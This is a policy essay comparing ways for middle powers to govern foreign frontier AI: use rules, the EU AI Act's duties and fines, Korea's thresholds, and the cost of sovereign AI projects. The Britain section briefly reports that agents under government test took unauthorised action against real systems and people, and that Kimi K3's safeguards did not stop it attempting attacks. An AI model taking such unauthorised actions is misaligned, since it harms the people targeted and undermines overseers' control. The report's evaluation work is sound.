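- **Misuse.** Criminals will target rich populations whose governments have prepared badly. A government that cannot regulate the models has to pay for defences, and Leicht thinks Europe's rearmament is a good opportunity to develop them.
- **Economic adjustment.** If AI replaces American workers, the United States can tax the companies that profit and support the people who lose their jobs. If it replaces Chilean workers, much of the money goes to companies that Chile cannot easily tax.
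- **Stability.** Countries that fall behind may go to war while they still have a chance of winning. Those that make essential parts of the chip supply chain might try to stop AI development altogether, at ruinous cost to themselves.

The size of the economic problem depends on how much faster the AI powers grow. Leicht thinks a gap of three percentage points a year is tolerable, but a gap of ten or more threatens a country's existence. If two economies start at the same size and only one grows, after a decade it will be about a third larger than the other at 3 per cent a year, and 2.6 times as large at 10 per cent.

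The essay's most convincing argument is its case for defences against misuse, which holds even if Leicht is wrong about outside pressure. No rule on developers can recall weights that are already public. But a government also needs to know which threats to defend against, and developers are usually the first to learn what their newest models can do. Chile's hospitals could protect themselves better if Chile could see the confidential incident reports that developers send to California. Good defences therefore depend partly on the access to developers that Leicht thinks is not worth fighting for.

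Leicht does not want many rules on AI use either. In *AI Is Not A Product*, he doubts that governments should regulate AI one field at a time, as they regulate products. AI will make some things worse and others better, and a regulator responsible for a single field cannot weigh one against the other. He fears "a technological revolution, supervised by Ernst & Young". A government that took his advice might write fewer AI rules for its hospitals than Howard would and spend more on protecting them.

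### Adopting frontier AI instead of building it

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) develops the positive side of this advice, urging middle powers to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Ball also co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier developers as companies, but that was advice for the United States, which can enforce such a rule.

The executive summary, from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, treats adoption as the work of a generation and leaves four questions open:

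- What contracts, technology and institutions could guarantee lasting access to imported models?
- How can governments reshape public services so that they benefit from AI?
- Which bottleneck in the AI economy could a country occupy to protect its income?
- How can a country support its citizens when income moves from wages to profits, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI?

Access rightly comes first, because a country that had rebuilt its public services around Anthropic's best models would have suffered badly when the company disabled them in June 2026. In *What AI Summits Are For*, Leicht expects international meetings to produce trade deals for AI, industrial policies and adoption plans, while America and China govern the technology itself. By the time Tom Reed interviewed him in June, Leicht also saw promise in middle powers jointly building their own frontier models,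 but thought this probably wouldn't happen. His fallback was for each country to ask what will still be scarce when intelligence is abundant. He called this an imperfect fix, because the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to move the industries that produce those scarce things home.

Leicht and Ball limit their advice to countries with working economies and bureaucracies, acknowledging that the least developed countries lack the "institutional substrate" for it. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) describes such gaps across the Global South, where nearly 43 per cent of people had no internet access. Skilled staff emigrate, and regulators have too few experts to enforce existing laws. By March 2024 only seven African countries had drafted a national AI strategy, and none had comprehensive AI regulation.

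This is also a serious problem for the general case for regulating use, which assumes a health regulator with enough inspectors to visit hospitals and enough knowledge to question them about AI. A country without such a regulator would gain more than Chile from strict rules on developers, because the developer would have made the model safer before it arrived, but such a country also has the least influence over whether those rules exist.

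### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues tested Leicht's account against the rules that governments have made. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the European Union, reading the original texts rather than summaries. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models, such as help with making biological weapons. They found 101 qualifying documents and looked in each for provisions in four areas.

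| Area | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Duties to assess risks to a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions make anyone send the results to a named authority |
| Evaluation | Duties to test a model or system, or to check claims about it | 136 provisions, six of them binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans on certain uses, abilities or results, and ways to detect a breach | 127 bans, 56 per cent of which name no way to detect a breach |
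| Incident reporting | Duties to report serious harm | 27 provisions, three of which set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 "confirmed absences". The researchers recorded an absence only after they had finished searching a jurisdiction and found nothing in that area, so readers can distinguish a country without a rule from one that nobody checked. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The researchers excluded defence and national security, where governments often keep rules unpublished and outsiders cannot tell whether one exists.

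Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. That count slightly overstates the gap because it includes France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. Seven others (Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa) have no binding instrument at all. The tenth is apparently the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions apply inside a financial free zone in Dubai.

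According to the abstract, only the European Union has binding law that requires model developers to evaluate their models. The detailed findings also include an article of South Korea's AI law. Either way, Britain, Japan, Chile and most of the others have no law under which they could make a developer test a model.

These governments have mostly regulated use. Of the 127 bans, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid an ability and 13 forbid a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on abilities. A government can add AI to an existing law against fraud or child abuse imagery fairly easily, because the police and courts already enforce it. Enforcing a ban on a dangerous ability would require someone to test the model before release.

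The mapping also supports the claim that existing regulators are effective within their own sectors. Five documents from financial authorities contain 21 provisions. None of the documents is a statute, but 15 of the provisions come from authorities that can enforce them. A bank in the Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. But these regulators usually learn of problems through reporting systems built for other purposes, so a bank may not have to report an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

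### Britain, Japan and Kenya

Britain has sixteen documents and 44 provisions, more than almost any other jurisdiction outside the European Union. Twelve provisions are binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Britain's main strength is its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to get around their safeguards. In July 2026 the institute recorded nineteen cases in which AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real systems or people. But companies choose which models to submit, and the institute cannot make them change anything. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have an evaluation body, and only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

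Japan has 25 provisions and no binding law, so it looks weaker than Britain on paper. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Firms that want government contracts have a further reason to comply, because Japan's purchasing guideline for generative AI sets conditions for suppliers. Guidance also changed business practice in Chile, where the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The researchers could not have learned about these effects from the legal texts. They held interviews about only three of the twenty jurisdictions, so the 22 per cent figure may miss other cases where guidance works like law or where nobody enforces the law.

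Kenya has a national AI strategy and a code of practice but no binding rules, though its draft rules are among the strictest. A bill introduced in February 2026 would require developers to assess their models' risks, task a regulator with accrediting auditors, and create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Brazil, Chile and Nigeria have comparable bills, but none had passed by the end of July. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form. The researchers scored the jurisdictions on economic weight, computing resources, diplomacy and similar measures. Kenya came last, and several higher-scoring countries prefer voluntary schemes. The researchers ask whether governments with less of an AI industry write stricter rules, but twenty hand-picked jurisdictions are too few to answer the question. Kenya's commissioner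 would also need the kind of expert staff that the Tony Blair Institute found in short supply.

Kenya and Nigeria have more power over foreign technology companies than their lack of binding AI provisions suggests. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Nigeria's competition and consumer commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 for taking Nigerian users' data without permission. Two months later, Kenyan courts allowed former Facebook moderators to pursue a $1.6 billion claim under labour law. The same laws would apply to a company that misused a general-purpose model, although neither case involved one. Schwab and colleagues left out most laws that don't mention AI, but many supporters of use rules want governments to rely on those laws.

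Schwab and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that these governments have already made the change Leicht recommends. They base this on their finding that most of the governments' rules apply to public services, online platforms, banks and other users of AI. But Leicht asked mainly for defences, economic adjustment and adoption, and the researchers deliberately left out policies on computing access, skills and industry. A government could protect its hospitals from cyberattack, retrain its workers and put AI into every ministry, and still have an empty row in the mapping. South Africa's row is empty because it withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

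## The case for reaching foreign developers through the market

The European Union is the main exception to the pattern that Schwab and colleagues found. It has no frontier developer by their test, yet by regulating access to its market, it requires OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to test their models for dangerous abilities. A company in California may train any model it likes, but it has duties under EU law once it offers the model to customers there. Governments have long regulated imported cars and medicines in the same way.

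A government can use a market-access rule to regulate the company that can correct the model, even if that company is based abroad. But a developer can always escape the rule by leaving the market, so the rule's strength depends on how valuable the market is to the developer.

### Which companies and models the EU covers

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers any "provider" (the Act's word for a developer) that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. If the software firm in Singapore sold its record-summarising tool to a hospital in Madrid, the Act would apply to the hospital, the firm and the Californian developer.

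A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts paid access, downloads, cloud services and apps built on the model as placing it on the market. It also counts some internal use, such as running the model for a process essential to a service the developer sells. Article 2 otherwise excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

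The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. The model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be suitable for building into other products. Because this definition contains no number, the Commission's guidelines add a practical test. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with one billion parameters passes that mark after about 17 trillion training tokens:

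6 × 10⁹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²³ operations

This threshold is a thousandth of the American one for frontier models, so it covers far more companies. It is only indicative. A model above it may fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow job, and a versatile model below it may still qualify.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the limit is 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The Singapore firm would use far less than that to fine-tune on patients' records. Even a company that exceeded the limit would only have to document its own changes.

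### The presumption of systemic risk

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act sets out the heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so a notification may be due before training ends, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A rule about sales can therefore create a duty while the model is still being trained.

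The developer may try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing in the same notification that its model is an exception. It has to prove this, and arguing does not delay the heavier duties, which apply from the moment the model reaches the threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to compute thresholds, because the Commission could designate a small reasoning model like o1-mini if its capabilities matched those of the leading models. The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, because the duty to notify depends on the model's capabilities, which are only presumed from the compute threshold. But a developer may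 not accept that a model below the threshold qualifies, and officials would then have to notice the model themselves.

### What developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
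- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for copyright holders who have refused to let developers use their work;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before it offers a model, again with an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The representative gives officials a contact in Europe, but this helps less if the developer refuses to pay a fine, because the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to the provider and not to the representative.

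Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and the machines it runs on, and evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of risks includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as the American laws do. It also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so a chatbot that slowly misled millions of voters could fall under the EU's rules even if it killed no one and caused less than a billion dollars in damage.

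### The legal weight of the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how well a developer must guard its weights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. Under it, a signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that standard, adds safeguards where needed, and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office.

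Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the legal duties it covers either way. Article 53 lets them rely on the Code to show that they comply until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A developer that follows such a standard will be legally presumed to comply, a presumption the article does not give to signatories of the Code. A developer that uses neither has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

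Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other developers more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. These are good reasons to sign, but Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act bind Meta whether it signs or not.

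### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has had three powers, which Christoph describes as a sequence of increasingly serious steps:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or the scientific panel raises an alarm, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which can include source code.
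3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk and, in the worst cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before the second or third step, the office may open a structured dialogue. If a developer then offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases. A recall would work well against a model that customers pay to access, but not against weights people have already downloaded.

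The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could lose 15 per cent of it. The Commission can impose these fines for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, and for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. California's maximum, by comparison, is $1 million per violation.

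The EU has given developers longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models they released there before August 2025 into line with its rules on developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm also reports that the EU has postponed its main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The EU has begun to enforce its rules on developers before its main rules on risky uses, the reverse of what supporters of regulating AI use recommend.

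The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the recipients had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the office's informal talks. Companies that expect no penalty can evidently ignore a market-access rule for a year.

### South Korea's narrower rule

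South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Its strictest safety duties resemble the EU's. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

The decree that implements the act applies these duties only if a system meets three conditions at once:

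- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology of the time;
- its risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The estimate from Mistral's chips put the training of its Large 4 model at roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about four times the EU's threshold and less than half of Korea's. The EU would therefore presume that the model poses systemic risk, and Mistral would have to evaluate it for dangerous abilities or rebut the presumption. Korea would not apply its safety duties, even if Mistral sold the model to the same kind of customer in Seoul. A developer could also fall under Korea's duties but not the EU's, by offering a model above both thresholds in Korea and keeping it out of Europe.

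In the EU, passing the compute threshold is normally enough to trigger the heavier duties, and the Commission can also designate a model that has not passed it. In Korea, a model must pass the compute threshold and meet other conditions too. An ageing model might drop out of the Korean rules because it no longer uses the most advanced technology, but for it to leave the EU rules, the EU would have to raise its threshold or accept the developer's arguments. Korea's approach keeps officials focused on the frontier, but a company can dispute the second and third conditions much more easily than a compute total.

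Korea requires a foreign company with no office in the country to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of several size thresholds, such as a million daily users there. The EU's equivalent requirement has no minimum size. The maximum Korean fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is too small to matter much to a large developer, which would comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry.

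### The Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide even when no other government requires them to. A customer in Chile might therefore benefit from EU rules that Chile had no part in writing. The effect requires a market too valuable to leave, regulators able to enforce strict rules, and a product that is expensive to make in separate versions.

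Whether a European rule changes what a developer does elsewhere depends on what the rule requires as well as on how strict it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule requires a safeguard. Applying the safeguard outside Europe as well would cost the developer €30 million a year, while training, testing and maintaining a separate European version of its model would cost €80 million a year. The developer saves €50 million a year by using the safeguard everywhere. If the rule instead requires only a report to the AI Office, which adds €1 million a year, the developer writes the report for Europe and nobody else receives it.

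The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the usual example of success. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's argument that AI is different. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data and record consent, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and customers elsewhere the minimum. Running both tiers is cheap because the expensive part, the model, already exists. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, since EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even then, the EU would have to specify its requirements early enough to influence training.

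Iradukunda, also cited by Schwab and colleagues, disagrees. The safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model, not to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so the Code becomes a global minimum for the companies that sign it.

Both arguments are partly right, because the EU's rules combine duties of both kinds.

| Duty | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
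|---|---|
| Technical documents and incident reports | Yes, by sending them only to European authorities |
| Summary of training content | No, because anyone can read it once it is public |
| Copyright policy | Only by training another model on different data |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No, if the same model is on sale elsewhere |
| Safeguards trained into the model | Only by maintaining a second set of weights |
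| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, by switching them on for European customers |
| Protection of weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief needs only one copy |

Christoph's argument is strongest for documents, which are very important to regulators, because Chile would not automatically receive any of the confidential ones. Iradukunda's argument is strongest for testing and security. If a developer finds during its European tests that a model helps people make biological weapons, and trains the model to refuse, the hospital in Santiago also gets the safer model.

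Filters are the weak point in Iradukunda's case. Developers often block dangerous requests with a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. They could use a strict filter in Madrid and a loose one in Santiago without changing the weights. Anthropic's trouble in separating foreign users from Americans in June 2026 suggests that such a split is not always simple. But location is easier to check than nationality, and a company with months to prepare would probably manage it. A developer that publishes its weights cannot rely on filters, so any safeguard it wants to keep has to be in the weights, which are the same in every country.

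It is also hard to tell which government, if any, deserves the credit. A Chilean who reads OpenAI's safety framework may be benefiting from Californian law, EU law or the company's own policy. The clearest evidence for a Brussels Effect would be developers giving customers outside Europe a safeguard that the Code requires but American law does not.

### Markets smaller than Europe's

Few governments could repeat what the EU has done. A developer might earn €4 billion a year in the EU and €40 million in Chile. A safety rule that cost it €100 million a year would be worth obeying to stay in the EU market, but the same rule in Chile would cost more than the developer earns there. Chile could instead require developers to give its regulators a copy of the documentation they already produce for the EU. This would cost them very little, although they might still resist sharing trade secrets with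 another government.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, offer smaller countries a different source of influence, in the companies that build products on other firms' models. They expect this market to look like ordinary software, with room for many small and medium-sized firms, because fine-tuning a model takes far less money than training one. They recommend that governments keep it diverse and competitive, for several reasons:

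- No small group of giants can press together for lenient enforcement, and a firm that obeys the rules wants its rivals to obey them too. It may report them or sue them.
- Regulators have a better chance of hiring people who understand the products, because they compete with fewer rich companies for staff.
- Firms that build on a model want its developer to face rules as well, since they would get a safer product and could share liability for harm.

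Finally, local firms can help hold a foreign developer to account. Under EU law, a company that builds on a general-purpose model may complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the AI Act. Such a company works with the model every day and may notice a fault long before an official does. A diverse market also makes a threat to exclude a developer more believable. If Chilean hospitals used tools built on five different models, the health ministry could suspend one without closing wards, whereas it would hesitate to suspend even a dangerous model if every tool ran on it.

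Many firms can still depend on one developer, so a country would need competition among the underlying models as well as among the products built on them. Developers such as OpenAI sell their own products directly to the public, and the EU recently gave its AI Office sole authority over systems that a company builds on its own model. The more customers buy directly from developers, the fewer local firms there are that a government can regulate or that might complain.

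*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), similarly advises the EU to combine the AI Act with competition law so that private power over AI is less concentrated. It acknowledges that officials can watch a few large companies more easily than many small ones. But a government that depends on a few companies is also more likely to serve their interests. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though dispersing private power is unlikely to favour either company.

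Hacker and colleagues think only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce digital rules abroad, and they do not claim that competition alone would let Chile control a Californian developer. They advise other countries to work together on technical standards. Many standards bodies give each national member one vote, so Chile's vote can count as much as a larger country's. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to comply, which gives some standards legal force. Chile has no vote in the European bodies that write those standards, but it can help write international standards that those bodies may draw on.

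## The case for public investment in domestic AI

If an American company withdraws the model behind a hospital's AI tool, Chile's vote on technical standards won't keep the tool running. Supporters of public investment want governments to pay for AI that nobody abroad can switch off. National programmes with this aim are usually called "sovereign AI". A few governments hope to help build a frontier model, but most want only enough hardware and expertise to run and check models trained by others.

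### What public money can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough, order-of-magnitude estimates of what each option would cost a state that starts with little AI capacity of its own.

| What the government buys | Likely cost | Control gained |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one training programme in 2026 and perhaps $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, plus billions for the computing centre | Decisions about training data, safety tuning and release |
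| A smaller national model | Less than $10 million to fine-tune an open-weight model | Better performance in local languages and specialist fields |
| Domestic hardware to run models | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A service that no foreign supplier can cut off |
| Testing capacity | Tens of millions of dollars a year, including skilled people | Independent knowledge of what a model can do |
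| Skilled people | Part of the testing budget | The ability to adapt, run and question any model |

Running a model domestically requires computing equipment as well as a copy of the model's weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that price, the equipment to run one copy of Kimi K3 would cost $2 million to $3 million. A national health service would need many copies, as well as buildings, power and staff. Mistral's Large 4 needs only four to eight chips, so the cost depends heavily on the choice of model.

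A model behind the frontier is good enough for much of what a government does. Woodward and Rogoyski give examples from cyber defence, such as sorting through security logs and deciding which software to repair first. They warn that attackers may still have a better model.

Testing is useful even to a government that owns no models. Britain had no legal power over Moonshot, but its AI Security Institute and the American counterpart published their own assessment of the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before the company's deadline for publishing the model's weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

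The cost of skilled people is the hardest on the list to estimate. A government needs them for every other item, and they can leave. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80 per cent in 2025, which may help other countries keep their own.

### Why the frontier keeps getting more expensive

The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has risen by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At the same time, researchers keep finding more efficient methods, which halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Suppose a frontier model cost $50 million to train in 2023. Three years later the costs would be:

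matching the old model: $50 million × (½)^(36/8) ≈ $2 million

training a new frontier model: $50 million × 2.4³ ≈ $690 million

This assumes that cost falls in proportion to compute, and it doesn't account for cheaper chips. States of almost any size can therefore afford the capabilities of a few years ago, but a government that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay several times more for each new model.

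### Leicht's $500 billion project

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advised governments to stay out of a race they could not win and to buy only enough computing power to run essential models at home. After the United States withdrew Anthropic's best models in June 2026, he estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that a coalition of allies would need about $500 billion over four years to compete.

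He argues that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the US government is too volatile for any ally to rely on its permission to use them. If both claims are true, a country needs its own frontier model, whatever it costs.

Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the United States withholds its best models, followers can no longer learn from observing how they perform, and American developers would be using those models to speed up their own research. If the United States keeps selling access, he thinks most countries would do better to import the models and spend the money on using them well.

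The likeliest members of the coalition are the EU, Canada and Australia, with a standing invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. They would own a company organised like the American developers. His cost estimates are:

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres to house them | $275 billion to $300 billion |
| Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters' support | $80 billion |
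| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI firms | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht says his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot, but they look plausible beside other estimates. The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. At Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of almost $40 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost $200 billion to $240 billion. Leicht allows for more because the coalition would be new to building them and would be buying in a crowded market.

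He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but paying them $5 million to $8 million a year each, as he proposes, would come to $3 billion to $5 billion over four years. The difference is small compared with the nearly $300 billion cost of the hardware.

Leicht's total is far higher than the cost of the final training run, which is only a small part of a developer's work. Researchers also need computing power for failed experiments, further training, and the AI agents that write much of their code. For this reason, he thinks reports of Chinese models trained for a few million dollars are misleading. The coalition would save money at first because it would not have to run its models for hundreds of millions of customers.

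Spread evenly, the project would cost:

$500 billion ÷ 4 years = $125 billion a year

Stanford HAI puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, so the coalition would spend about 44 per cent as much each year on a single developer. Anthropic, by comparison, raised $65 billion in its funding round of May 2026. European governments would have to spend far more on AI than they have before, as their AI contracts totalled about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024. However, Leicht points out that they found hundreds of billions for the pandemic and the energy crisis.

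Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that middle-sized economies pool their resources. The *Blueprint* is more optimistic about hardware. It concludes that existing and planned computing power in Europe and its partners could probably produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

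Leicht's project is the only option here that would give governments without a frontier developer full authority over one, but he would keep officials out of its technical work. Each member would appoint a senior "czar" to tell the company which policy limits it could not cross and to explain the company's needs to ministers. Countries outside the core group could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights. If Chile joined on those terms, it would have a more reliable supplier but little say over how the supplier trained its models.

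### Objections to the project

Leicht admits that the project has no ordinary business case. American developers pay for their next model partly with revenue from the current one, and even rich companies struggle in second place. He notes that xAI now rents computing power to its competitor Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The coalition's governments would have to be the first customers, and might have to push private firms to choose its model over better American ones, which would make those firms less competitive. The members would also have to keep paying after the fourth year, because newer models would soon overtake theirs.

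Leicht replies that governments should treat the company as a defence contractor. They would own its shares, as European states did with Airbus, and could sell some later if it succeeded. This is reasonable if the premises hold, since governments don't expect defence spending to make a profit. But a government that doubts the premises would be putting a lot of public money into one very risky company.

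The United States could also try to stop the project. Reed says the likely measures are tariffs, less intelligence sharing, a ban on chip exports and restrictions on American coding agents. Washington could offer individual members good terms to leave, so Leicht wants members to commit money they cannot take back. He also wants the coalition to threaten to withhold parts of the chip supply chain, including Dutch chipmaking machines. South Korean memory chips would strengthen the threat, but he doubts South Korea would reliably join.

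The most awkward objection is that a project to escape dependence on the United States would begin by ordering about 3 million chips designed there. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would lobby Washington to protect such a large customer. Relying on American chips is still less dangerous than relying on a model sold over the internet, because chips already in a French data centre would keep working after an export ban. But the coalition could not buy the next generation of chips, and its model would soon fall behind.

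Leicht himself thinks the project is very unlikely to happen. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. The warning is fair, because Leicht's choice between a frontier model and no model leaves out temporary interruptions in access. In 2026, foreign users regained access to the more widely used of Anthropic's two models within three weeks. A hospital could have got through those weeks with a much weaker model running on local machines.

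### Attracting an existing laboratory

A government might instead persuade an American developer to move some of its work abroad. Leicht considered this in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* in March 2026, after the US defence secretary threatened to bar Anthropic from military supply chains. Some Europeans wanted to invite the whole company to move.

Leicht thinks a complete move is impossible for now. Anthropic had about a million chips coming into use at one Amazon site, whereas all the machines in EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme, had roughly 57,000. If the company left, the US government could cut it off from data centres in the United States. It would also lose easy access to American investors while preparing to go public. He advises against even publicly inviting the company to move, since Anthropic would have to reject the offer loudly to avoid further punishment.

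He recommends a gradual approach, in which a group of allies asks developers what would make them expand abroad. The group could offer:

- long government contracts, including for security work;
- investment from pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and large companies;
- early access to chipmaking equipment and industrial partners;
- lower corporate taxes and faster permits for data centres and power plants;
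- exceptions to copyright and data protection law, so that developers could train models as freely as in the United States.

Speed would matter too. Leicht told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that developers expect a large data centre to take 18 to 24 months.

A country that hosted an AI developer's operations would gain tax revenue, and it could enforce its contracts and laws against the developer's property there. Data centres alone would mainly give it leverage over access to models. To influence how a model is built, it would need to host the researchers who train it, as Britain does with some of Google DeepMind's staff. Even without training models itself, the country could then inspect their work and penalise the company that employed them.

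The last item on the list would weaken that authority. A government that attracts a developer by exempting it from copyright law gives up one of its main rules on training, and other countries may offer to give up more. Leicht's approach would cost far less than $500 billion, but the government would also have to promise to regulate lightly.

### What governments have bought so far

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, indexes government-backed sovereign AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Most pay for computing power. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money disclosed, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, though the totals combine announced plans with money already spent.

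More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or roughly half of the total, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after the index first appeared in April 2026, but a project without a foreign partner can still run on imported chips.

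The model projects also depend on foreign work. Of the 25 that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. These governments can change how Llama behaves in local use, but Meta chose most of its training data. Another 21 projects have trained models from scratch, and CNAS judges all of these models to be far behind the frontier.

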